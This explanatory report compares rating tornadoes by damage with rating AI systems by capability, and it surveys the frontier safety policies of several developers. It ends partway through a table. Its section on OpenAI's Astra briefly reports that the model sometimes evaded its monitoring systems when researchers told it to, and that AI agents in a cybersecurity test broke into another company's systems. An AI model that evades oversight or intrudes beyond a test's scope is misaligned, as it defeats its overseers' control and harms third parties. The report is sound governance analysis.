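# Rating AI systems by observed damage or by capability

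## What is the difference between rating by damage and rating by capability?

The Fujita scale, which the meteorologist Ted Fujita introduced in 1971, rates tornadoes by the damage they leave behind. Instruments rarely record the wind at ground level inside a tornado, so the damage is usually the best evidence of its strength. AI developers and regulators similarly assign AI systems to risk tiers, which determine the safeguards or restrictions that apply to each system. The leading developers mostly assign tiers by testing what a system can do before they release it. A tier could instead be based on the harm a system has caused, as a tornado's rating is.

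### How surveyors rate a tornado

The United States replaced the original Fujita scale with the Enhanced Fujita scale in February 2007. The National Weather Service's *The Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF Scale)* describes how trained staff rate a tornado. They visit its track and identify what it hit, using 28 damage indicators that include small barns, motels, strip malls and hardwood trees. They then judge how badly each object was damaged, from the first visible marks to total destruction. Each degree of damage has an expected wind speed, a lower bound and an upper bound. Surveyors go below the expected speed if the construction was weak and above it if the construction was unusually solid. They repeat this for several structures, and the strongest wind that the evidence supports anywhere along the path determines the category.

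The Storm Prediction Center's *The Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF Scale)* gives the example of a tornado that knocks down the walls of homes in a neighbourhood. The indicator is a one- or two-family house, and the degree of damage is 8, meaning that most walls on the bottom floor have collapsed. That damage implies a wind between 127 and 178 mph, with an expected value of 152 mph, so the tornado is rated EF3.

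| Rating | Estimated three-second gust | Weather Service label |
|---|---|---|
| EF0 | 65–85 mph | Weak |
| EF1 | 86–110 mph | Moderate |
| EF2 | 111–135 mph | Significant |
| EF3 | 136–165 mph | Severe |
| EF4 | 166–200 mph | Extreme |
| EF5 | over 200 mph | Catastrophic |
| EFU | no estimate | Unknown |

These speeds are estimates, and the Weather Service deliberately keeps them separate from measurements. The National Weather Service (2021) instructs its offices not to change a rating based on wind speeds from Doppler radar, because those speeds describe the air above the ground. A sample entry in the instructions officially rates a tornado EF2 based on its damage, even though a nearby mobile radar measured winds of 170 mph at about 300 feet, which would fit an EF4.

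Surveyors rate a tornado "unknown" (EFU) when it leaves no damage they can rate. It may cross open land without trees or buildings, or stay over a lake. It may also cross ground that an earlier tornado has already wrecked, or travel beside a larger tornado whose damage the survey team cannot distinguish from its own. WDRB (2025), a Kentucky television station, reported on one that touched down near Seymour, Indiana, in July 2025. The tornado was ten yards wide and clearly visible on video, but it was rated EFU because it damaged nothing. An EFU rating means that evidence of the wind's strength is missing, whereas EF0 means surveyors found that the wind was weak.

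### From damage back to strength

How much damage a tornado does depends on the strength of the wind, on exposure (what stands in its path) and on vulnerability (how easily those things break). As a rough formula:

damage = strength × exposure × vulnerability

A surveyor observes the damage and wants to estimate the tornado's strength. Rearranging the formula gives strength = damage ÷ (exposure × vulnerability), so the estimate can only be as good as the surveyor's knowledge of exposure and vulnerability. The true relation is more complicated than a product, but the formula shows where the inference fails. If exposure is zero, as in an empty field, damage is zero at every wind speed and the division is undefined, so the appropriate rating is EFU (unknown).

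The Enhanced Fujita scale works as well as it does because specialists accounted for vulnerability in advance. According to the American Meteorological Society's *Enhanced Fujita Scale*, the link between damage and wind speed came from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates. The wind speeds are still quite uncertain. The range for the collapsed house, 127 to 178 mph, runs from EF2 to EF4, so a surveyor who knew nothing about how the house was built could justify any of those three ratings.

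Tornado ratings also partly correct for exposure, because surveyors do not add up losses. A tornado that flattens one farmhouse can receive the same rating as one that flattens five hundred similar houses. The Weather Service warns its staff not to write that a tornado "strengthened" when it entered a city, because it may only have hit more buildings.

The same three factors apply to AI. Strength is what the system can do, exposure is how widely people use it and what it can affect, and vulnerability is how easily the people, assets and other systems within reach come to harm. Suppose a developer releases one model to a hundred vetted users and an identical copy to a hundred million members of the public. If one member of the public in 100,000 tries to use it to break into a computer network, and one attempt in ten succeeds because of the model's help, the public release leads to about 1,000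 attempts and 100 break-ins. At the same rates, the small release would have about one chance in ten thousand of leading to even one break-in, and vetting should lower that further. Someone rating by damage would put the two copies in very different tiers, while someone rating by capability would put them in the same tier even though the expected harm differs by a factor of a million.

Which rating is mistaken depends on what the tier is for. If the tier should describe the model, the damage rating is mistaken because it classes a system as weak when it only has few users. The capability rating is mistaken if the tier should describe the current danger to the public, because it leaves out most of what determines that danger.

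Something close to this happened in June 2026, when Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI likewise gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

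The real case is harder to interpret than the invented one because exposure and safeguards changed together. A clean record for Fable 5 might mean that the classifiers work, and one for Mythos 5 might mean that Anthropic chose its partners well, but neither would show that the underlying model is weak. Tests can measure capability more directly. Axios reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

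### Where each threshold draws its line

A threshold is the boundary between one tier and the next. Most AI thresholds in use appear in frontier safety policies, which are developers' published rules for when a highly capable model needs stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds by the quantity they measure and by what they can be used for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, follows much the same scheme in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) and adds another type of threshold.

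A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. Compute is easy to count, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute than people once thought necessary. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

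A capability threshold is a tier boundary defined by what a model can do. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators usually judge whether a model has reached the threshold by testing it before release, and the result depends partly on elicitation, their effort to bring out the model's full capability. In the formula, the threshold depends only on strength. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine.

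A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, so it covers all three factors. US aviation guidance, for instance, limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

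Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the better idea in principle. These thresholds are defined directly in terms of what society cares about, and they allow cyber and biological dangers to be measured in one unit, such as expected deaths. A company also commits to an acceptable level of risk before it knows its own result, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result was fine. But AI risk is hard to estimate because, they found, there is little data from past incidents. Aviation regulators have long records of failures, while estimates for AI must rest on modelling and expert judgment. A company that wants a low number can also exploit the uncertainty to produce one.

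Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A company should first set a risk threshold, then map how a model could lead to harm, then find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it for decisions. The researchers also criticize companies for mostly considering, as of 2024, whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and giving little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict because it overlooks exposure (attackers may lack access to the model) and vulnerability (defenders may improve).

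### A named outcome can still be a forecast

The Forum adds the outcome-based threshold, which this report calls outcome-defined. It names a harmful outcome, and evaluators judge whether a model could contribute to it. Meta is the usual example. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, identifies catastrophic outcomes in three areas (chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control) and the scenarios that might bring them about. The preceding *Frontier AI Framework* set thresholds by how far a model "would uniquely enable" such a scenario.

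Ratings under Meta's outcome-based policy are predictions, as the word "would" shows. A model can reach the highest level without anyone having been harmed, and the evidence comes from tests and imagined attack scenarios, much as it does for a capability threshold. The policy's name can therefore mislead readers into treating it as the AI counterpart of the Fujita scale, which rates tornadoes by the damage they have done.

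A damage-based threshold is a boundary that a system crosses only when measured harm or recorded incidents reach a set level. The difference is easiest to see with the same number in both. The UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. Two invented rules could borrow that figure:

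- A system enters the top tier if evaluators conclude that it could enable an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.
- A system enters the top tier once attacks that it enabled have killed more than 1,000 people.

Only the rule about past deaths is damage-based. A quick way to classify any proposed threshold is to check whether a system can cross it before harming anyone. This is possible for compute, capability, risk and outcome-defined thresholds, but not for damage-based ones, however dangerous the system is.

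### Setting a tier, revising it, or filing a report

Observed harm can also play smaller roles than deciding a system's tier. Much of the disagreement about damage-based rating goes away once people say which role they mean.

Harm can set an AI system's tier in the same way that damage sets a tornado's rating, with no earlier rating to start from. This use of harm needs the strongest evidence, because somebody has to establish what the system contributed. Koessler and colleagues borrow the but-for test from law, under which a model counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, they prefer to count the marginal contribution, meaning the harm beyond what would have occurred without the system. They want it measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths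 from sharks. But the meaning of "without the system" is unsettled. If an attacker could have used either of two equally capable models, the harm would have occurred without the one actually used, so a strict but-for test would not count that model as a cause. The Forum describes a related danger called "risk creep", in which many models each increase risk by too little to cross any threshold while the total keeps growing. Tornado surveyors face a simpler version of the attribution problem when two tornadoes travel together, and they may rate the smaller one unknown.

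A developer can instead set a provisional tier by other means, such as tests, and use observed harm to revise it. Incidents move the system up, and a long period of heavy use without incidents moves it down. The evidence then only has to show that the earlier judgment was wrong. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are also useful for this. Koessler and colleagues want companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, partly to work out where capability thresholds should lie. Moving a system down needs more care than moving it up, because a lack of incidents might only mean low exposure.

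The lightest use of observed damage is an incident trigger, a rule that requires an action such as a report or a review after a specified event. The EU AI Act requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, in addition to its compute threshold. A model can therefore enter the stricter class because of its training compute, with no harm on record. If a serious incident occurs years later, the provider must report it, but the model's class does not change.

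## How well has rating by damage worked for tornadoes and other hazards?

Damage surveys have given the United States a long and nearly complete record of its tornadoes, but the record understates how strong many of them were. Meteorologists had suspected this since at least the 1980s, but they could measure the error only after collecting radar readings from many tornadoes that the National Weather Service had also rated.

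### Radar readings against official ratings

Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues (2021), in *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate*, compared official damage ratings with winds measured by Doppler On Wheels, a set of truck-mounted radars that crews drive close to storms. Between 1995 and 2006 they mapped winds within 500 metres of the ground in 120 tornadoes on the Great Plains. All came from supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that cause most tornado damage and deaths. The researchers assigned each tornado a category based on its strongest measured wind and compared that with its official rating, which they could find for 82 of the tornadoes.

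The official ratings averaged about 1.5 categories lower than the radar readings, a gap of roughly 45 mph. About four in five of the tornadoes were rated at least one category too low, and about one in five were at least three categories too low. At most 6% were rated too high. Some of the EF0 ratings were defaults for tornadoes that nobody had formally surveyed, but the gap was still 1.2 categories among the 45 tornadoes rated EF1 or higher.

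Between 20% and 25% of the tornadoes had winds capable of EF4 or EF5 damage, depending on which radar readings the researchers counted. (One news article, *Evidence suggests that many tornados are bigger and stronger than reported* (2021), wrongly gave 20% as the share of EF5 tornadoes alone.) The Weather Service gave those two ratings to only 1% of all tornadoes in the same region and season. Part of that difference arose because the radar crews targeted the storms most likely to produce strong tornadoes, so the radar figure does not represent US tornadoes in general. Among the 82 tornadoes with both kinds of evidence, 7% had an official rating of EF4 or EF5, which is a fairer comparison for the radar figure than 1%.

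Radar measurements also have errors. Radar can pick up gusts of less than a second, whereas the Enhanced Fujita scale uses three-second gusts. It also detects only motion towards or away from the truck, so the researchers had to estimate the rest of the wind. When they left out their adjustments, 13% to 21% of the tornadoes still reached EF4 or EF5. Radar can also read too low, for example when the wind peaks between two scans. Radar error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

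### Why open country lowers a rating

Wurman and colleagues calculated a peak wind of about 183 mph for a tornado that crossed rural Nebraska on 22 May 2004. That speed fits an EF4, but the official rating is EF0. The tornado was small and passed over land with almost no buildings. Its rating may have been a default, because the Weather Service used to record tornadoes without ratable damage as F0 or EF0. The "unknown" rating came into practical use only in 2016, according to *Changes in Tornado Climatology Accompanying the Enhanced Fujita Scale* (Edwards, Brooks and Cohn, 2021). For most of the record, a zero rating can mean either that the wind was weak or that there was no ratable damage.

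Even careful surveyors can only detect winds up to the strength that destroys whatever was there. If a flimsy barn collapses completely at 110 mph, its remains look much the same after a 200 mph wind. Lyza, Brooks and Krocak (2025) note in *Where Have the EF5s Gone?* that only 12 of the scale's 28 damage indicators have wind ranges that extend into EF5. Only four, none of them common on farmland, have an expected wind speed that reaches EF5 at any degree of damage: large shopping malls, mid-rise buildings, high-rise buildings, and institutional buildings such as hospitals.

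These errors do not average out over many tornadoes, because a rating is based on the worst damage and a lack of sturdy buildings can only lower it. Wurman and colleagues expect the underrating to be smaller in the Southeast, where there are more buildings.

More buildings would not remove the whole error. Earlier research that Lyza and other colleagues published in 2024 indicated that the scale's wind speeds are probably too low for strong tornadoes, whatever they hit. Wurman, who belonged to the forum that revised the scale, told Larson (2013), in *Why a Killer Tornado Got Only a "3" Rating*, that those speeds were still guesses, though very smart ones, made by six experts.

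Engineers had made the opposite complaint about the original Fujita scale, that it overestimated wind speeds. The tornado that struck Moore, Oklahoma, in 1999 has an F5 rating, but a later engineering study concluded that its winds were probably at F2 speeds when they destroyed buildings. Experts have inferred very different wind speeds from similar damage, and settling who is right requires independent measurements of the wind.

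### Twelve years without an EF5

No tornado in the United States was rated EF5 between May 2013 and June 2025. Lyza and colleagues asked whether the weather had changed. From 1880 to 2013, 59 of the 134 years had at least one tornado with the top rating, so 56% of years had none. If each year is independent, the probability of ten such years in a row is 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.3%. Quiet years may cluster, though, which would make a long gap more likely. The researchers also found a more direct explanation in the rating scale.

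Under the original scale, a well-built house swept off its foundation counted as F5 damage. The Enhanced Fujita scale gives the same damage an expected wind speed of 200 mph, but EF5 starts at 201 mph. The committee originally calculated a start of 200 mph for EF5. It then rounded the top of each category to a multiple of 5, which moved 200 mph into EF4. A surveyor who applies the scale strictly can give a swept-away house an EF5 only if the house was stronger than the building code requires.

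Surveyors used the new scale for six years before the gap began, and in that time they still gave several EF5 ratings for swept-away houses without recording that the houses exceeded the code. Lyza and colleagues think such ratings probably stopped because surveyors applied the scale more strictly.

To test this, they counted how many tornadoes had only just missed the top category:

| Period and method | Top-rated tornadoes | All tornadoes rated 1 or higher | Share |
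|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 to January 2007, original scale | 28 | 17,375 | 0.16% |
| February 2007 to 2022, official ratings | 9 | 8,626 | 0.10% |
| February 2007 to 2022, with EF4s of 190–200 mph counted as EF5s | 23 | 8,626 | 0.27% |
| The same, without the outbreak of 26–28 April 2011 | 14 | 8,434 | 0.17% |

The adjustment raises the number of EF5s from 9 to 23. This rate is higher than under the old scale, but one extraordinary outbreak accounts for most of the excess, and without it the two periods nearly match. Anyone who looked only at the official ratings could have concluded that the most violent tornadoes had become rarer. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?* reports that Lyza considers a natural cause for the apparent decline highly unlikely.

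Besides the shift in the top category, recorded tornado paths became much wider as soon as surveyors began using the new scale. Edwards and colleagues found this by comparing the twelve years before the change with the twelve years after. The scale's designers had intended the old and new records to be interchangeable.

### El Reno and Enderlin

The widest tornado on record, 2.6 miles across, passed just south of El Reno, Oklahoma, on 31 May 2013. It killed eight people, all of them in vehicles. A research radar measured winds of at least 295 mph very close to the ground, almost 100 mph above the EF5 threshold, but the worst damage surveyors found was EF3. The strongest winds blew only in small vortices inside the larger tornado and, according to the National Weather Service, none of these hit a building.

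After considering the radar data, the local Weather Service office raised the rating to EF5. Headquarters rejected the change because its policy was to rate tornadoes only by damage. About three months after the tornado, Claims Journal's *NWS Officially Rates Oklahoma Tornado EF3, Not EF5* (2013) reported the final rating of EF3.

Meteorologists disagreed about this decision. Howard Bluestein of the University of Oklahoma told Larson that it seemed ridiculous to ignore measurements taken so near the ground. Jeff Snyder, who worked in Bluestein's laboratory, thought radar winds and damage estimates were not directly comparable. Radar data also exist for very few tornadoes. If the Weather Service used them when available, a tornado's category would depend partly on whether researchers had happened to chase it, which would make tornadoes harder to compare. The policy makes sense if the goal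 is a consistent record, but El Reno's category clearly misstates its strongest winds.

The tornado that ended the gap struck near Enderlin, North Dakota, on 20 June 2025 and killed three people. According to Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US*, the Weather Service first rated it a high-end EF3 because it had hit too few standard damage indicators to justify a higher rating. But it had also derailed 33 rail cars and thrown one of them, an empty tanker, about 475 feet. Engineers calculated the wind needed to tip the fully loaded grain cars and lift the tankers, and arrived at more than 210 mph.

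The National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) announced the new rating on 6 October, 108 days after the tornado. The tornado received an EF5 because a train happened to be in its path. It also swept a nearby farmstead clean, but the buildings there were too poorly anchored to support the highest rating.

Rail cars are not among the 28 standard indicators, but surveyors have relied on unusual evidence before. Fujita himself rated a 1990 tornado at Plainfield, Illinois, F5 solely because of what it did to a cornfield. Such evidence can correct a rating that would otherwise be too low, but it makes ratings depend more on which experts investigate and how much time they have. According to *The Development of New Dis for the EF-Scale*, the American Society of Civil Engineers and the American Meteorological Society began work in 2014 on a common standard for estimating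 tornado winds. In August 2026, the WeatherBrains podcast episode *EFU Clusterblank* was still discussing progress toward implementing the revised scale.

### What the scale does well

Despite these faults, no other method could have produced a comparable record of the more than 1,000 tornadoes in the United States each year. Damage remains after the tornado has gone, so a survey team can collect evidence days later, at a site nobody could have chosen in advance.

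Damage can also be rated from archives long after a tornado, when its winds can no longer be measured. When the Weather Service adopted the original scale in the 1970s, its staff could rate earlier tornadoes from photographs and newspaper reports, so the official record starts in 1950. Edwards and colleagues caution that these retrospective ratings seem to include too many F2s and too few F1s. Researchers can correct for such a bias once they find it.

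People use tornado ratings for work such as studying which weather conditions produce violent tornadoes and estimating long-term risk, where a delay of 108 days does little harm. The scale was never meant for warnings and does not measure tornadoes in real time (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Forecasters issue warnings based on radar and eyewitness reports. The Enderlin tornado lasted 19 minutes, so even a rating the next day could not have protected anyone from it. An AI model, however, may remain in use for months or years while people investigate what it has done.

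### Scales for other hazards

Scientists who study other hazards have made different choices about what to rate and when.

| Scale | What determines the rating | When experts can assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Fujita | Worst damage along the path | After the tornado |
| Earthquake magnitude | Size of the earthquake at its source | Within minutes of the earthquake |
| Earthquake intensity | Shaking and damage at one place | After the earthquake |
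| Saffir–Simpson (hurricanes) | Sustained wind speed | Before landfall |
| International Nuclear Event Scale | Harm, loss of containment or weakened defences | After an event, even a harmless one |
| Torino (asteroids) | Probability and energy of a collision | Often years before a possible collision |

Seismologists use separate numbers for the strength of an earthquake and for its effects. They calculate the moment magnitude, M, from the stiffness of the rock (μ), the area of the fault that slipped (A) and the average distance it slipped (D):

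M = ⅔ × (log₁₀(μAD) − 9.1)

The product μAD is in newton-metres. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Intensity, usually given on the Modified Mercalli scale from I to XII, describes how strongly the ground shook at a particular place and its effects there, so an earthquake with a single magnitude has different intensities in different places.

Earthquakes of similar magnitude can do very different amounts of damage. The Haitian earthquake of January 2010 had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed more than 100,000 people by most estimates. An earthquake near Christchurch, New Zealand, that September had a magnitude of 7.1, and no one died as a direct result. A scale based on deaths would put the two far apart, although they released similar amounts of energy. Rescuers need to know where the damage is, but engineers estimating what the next earthquake could do to a city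 also need the magnitude.

Hurricane categories come closer to a capability rating. The Saffir–Simpson scale rates a hurricane from 1 to 5 by its highest sustained wind speed, which forecasters can estimate from aircraft and satellites while the storm is still at sea. But wind is only one of the ways a hurricane kills. Katrina was a Category 3 storm when it reached Louisiana in 2005, and the flooding that followed made it one of the deadliest hurricanes in US history. The scale once included storm surge (the seawater that a storm pushes ashore), but the National Hurricane Center removed it in 2010 because surge also depends on the size of the storm and the shape of the coast. The category now measures only wind, so forecasters issue separate surge warnings.

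The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990. It rates events from 1 to 7, or 0 if they have no significance for safety. It has three criteria: harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and the failure of "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to prevent accidents. The worst of the three determines the rating. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear power station in Spain disabled several safety systems. No radioactive material escaped, but the event received a 3 because so little protection remained.

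This puts near misses on the same scale as disasters. However, failed defences alone cannot take an event above level 3, so levels 4 to 7 require damage or a release. Even those ratings can take time: Japanese authorities gave the Fukushima disaster lower ratings before raising it to level 7 in April 2011, a month after it began.

Astronomers have to rate an asteroid before it does any damage. The Torino scale, which they adopted at a meeting in Turin in 1999, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of a collision with its energy. In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 when its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 rose above 1%. The chance peaked at about 3%, and further observations then brought the rating down to 0. The earlier rating was reasonable because it reflected what astronomers knew about the orbit at the time.

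Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, modelled a six-colour scale on the Torino scale, based mainly on the probability of each catastrophe in the next century. They rated AI red and asteroids green. Their scale compares whole classes of danger, so it could not by itself rate one AI system above another. The Torino scale's main advantage is that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics and update it after each observation. Nobody has an equivalent method for calculating the probability that a particular AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, so an AI version of the scale would have to rely much more on judgment.

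### When damage is a good gauge of strength

Damage is most informative about a hazard's strength when the things exposed to it fail at many different levels of force. Surveyors can distinguish an EF1 tornado from an EF4 in a town with sheds, houses and reinforced buildings, but not in a wheat field. Attempted fraud and break-ins using AI could offer a similar range, because they are frequent and their targets run from careless individuals to well-defended banks. AI help with biological weapons offers almost no range. Few people have the skills and materials to use such help, so a dangerous model could cause no observable damage for years, and the first clear evidence could be a mass-casualty attack.

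Investigators also need to know how much force it takes to cause a given amount of damage, preferably from cases where somebody measured both. Seismologists estimate the magnitudes of earthquakes that predate seismographs by comparing old accounts of damage with modern earthquakes that have both an intensity map and an instrumental magnitude. Tornado researchers have fewer such cases, which is one reason they still argue about what wind speed it takes to remove a house. The equivalent for AI would be a set of incidents involving models whose abilities evaluators had already tested thoroughly.

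Investigators must be able to trace the damage to the event or system they are rating. They must also look for damage with roughly equal care everywhere, because a low rating may otherwise reflect only a poor search. If they change their criteria, they must reassess old cases so that the revision isn't mistaken for a change in the danger.

Even an accurate damage rating helps protect people only if it arrives in time to prevent further harm. That is possible when early harm is small, resembles the serious harm that might follow, and leaves time to respond. If the first serious harm could be a catastrophe, as with a large asteroid, people need a rating that does not depend on damage.

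## How do frontier AI companies set their risk thresholds today?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta assign risk tiers by judging what a model could do, mostly from tests they run before release. None of them places a model in a tier because it has already done a set amount of harm, though incidents can lead them to reconsider an assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold that depends partly on an effect they can observe, the speed of AI progress.

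### The four policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google's policy, which Google updated to version 3.1 in April 2026. Meta published version 2 of its framework in the same month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the four policies, but OpenAI was still using it to rate models in September 2026.

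| Company | What it assesses | When | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons, carry out sabotage, or automate research | In a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses of much more capable models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for each threshold, and stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry |
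| OpenAI | Whether a model has High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Before release, and earlier if a model might be dangerous during development | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google | Whether a model has reached a critical or tracked capability level | Before launch, and before large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities | Google's summary does not name a decision-maker | At critical levels, a detailed review of whether safeguards have made the risk manageable |
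| Meta | Whether a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe (Moderate or lower, High, Critical) | Before release, usually with repeat tests as training ends | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | High: release only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: limits on development too |

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses these figures to decide which dangers to test for. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers that also cover harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI based its best-known rating, that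 of the model Astra, on the *Preparedness Framework*.

Google defines a critical capability level as one at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its newer tracked levels are meant to help it spot less extreme risks sooner. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if someone could misuse the model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

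Crossing Anthropic's thresholds has weaker automatic consequences. Its policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if competitors ignore them. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already impose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

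Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds because one of them depends on how an AI system is used as well as on what it can do. This threshold applies to systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, but only if people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore be above the threshold inside a large AI company and below it in a small office where it only drafts letters.

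All these judgments depend on how much more people can do with the model than without it. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team with only the best AI models of 2023 would need to recruit. The fixed dates guard against "risk creep" because evaluators count all the gains since then, not just the gains since the previous model.

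The companies also try not to underestimate their models, an aim that METR found was common among safety policies. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. It starts with automated tests, each with a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold, and can then order expert testing or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group bases its judgment on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so a score alone does not settle the rating.

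### How OpenAI rated Astra

Astra was still in development when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the definition from the Preparedness Framework, under which a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

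- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not done when it wrote the policy. In August, it tightened its controls before reaching a final rating for Astra. It isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent. It also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI treated its uncertainty about Astra as a reason to apply stronger protection while it kept testing, whereas surveyors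 who cannot rate a tornado record it as "unknown" and take no further action.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Automated systems monitored activity for attempts to steal data or defeat safeguards, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. Staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

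OpenAI slowed this work in response to both the capability finding and a security incident. It began the two-week pause after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's conduct therefore does not show how much work the rating alone would have stopped.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the main evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra performed much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

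Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra was dangerous, but they do not automatically meet the definition of the Critical tier. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few pieces of software, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalize. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical tier could have read "many" more strictly.

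OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the model's system card, a technical safety document (OpenAI, 2026), still rate it Critical. The safeguards did not lower the rating because OpenAI rates what a model can do without them. OpenAI decided separately that the safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. In tests where users tried to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers had access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also reported that Astra sometimes evaded the systems monitoring it when researchers instructed it to.

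OpenAI can therefore sell a model in its highest tier to the public. The tier determines how much protection the model needs, and people outside OpenAI still have to decide whether to trust that protection. OpenAI's evidence for the rating did not include any harm that Astra had done to the public.

OpenAI's next policy may apply more directly to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this at the time.

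### From an imagined catastrophe to a test

Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". It starts with a catastrophe that it wants to prevent and works backwards to something that it can test. One of its examples from cybersecurity has four steps:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI automatically finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or significant financial loss |
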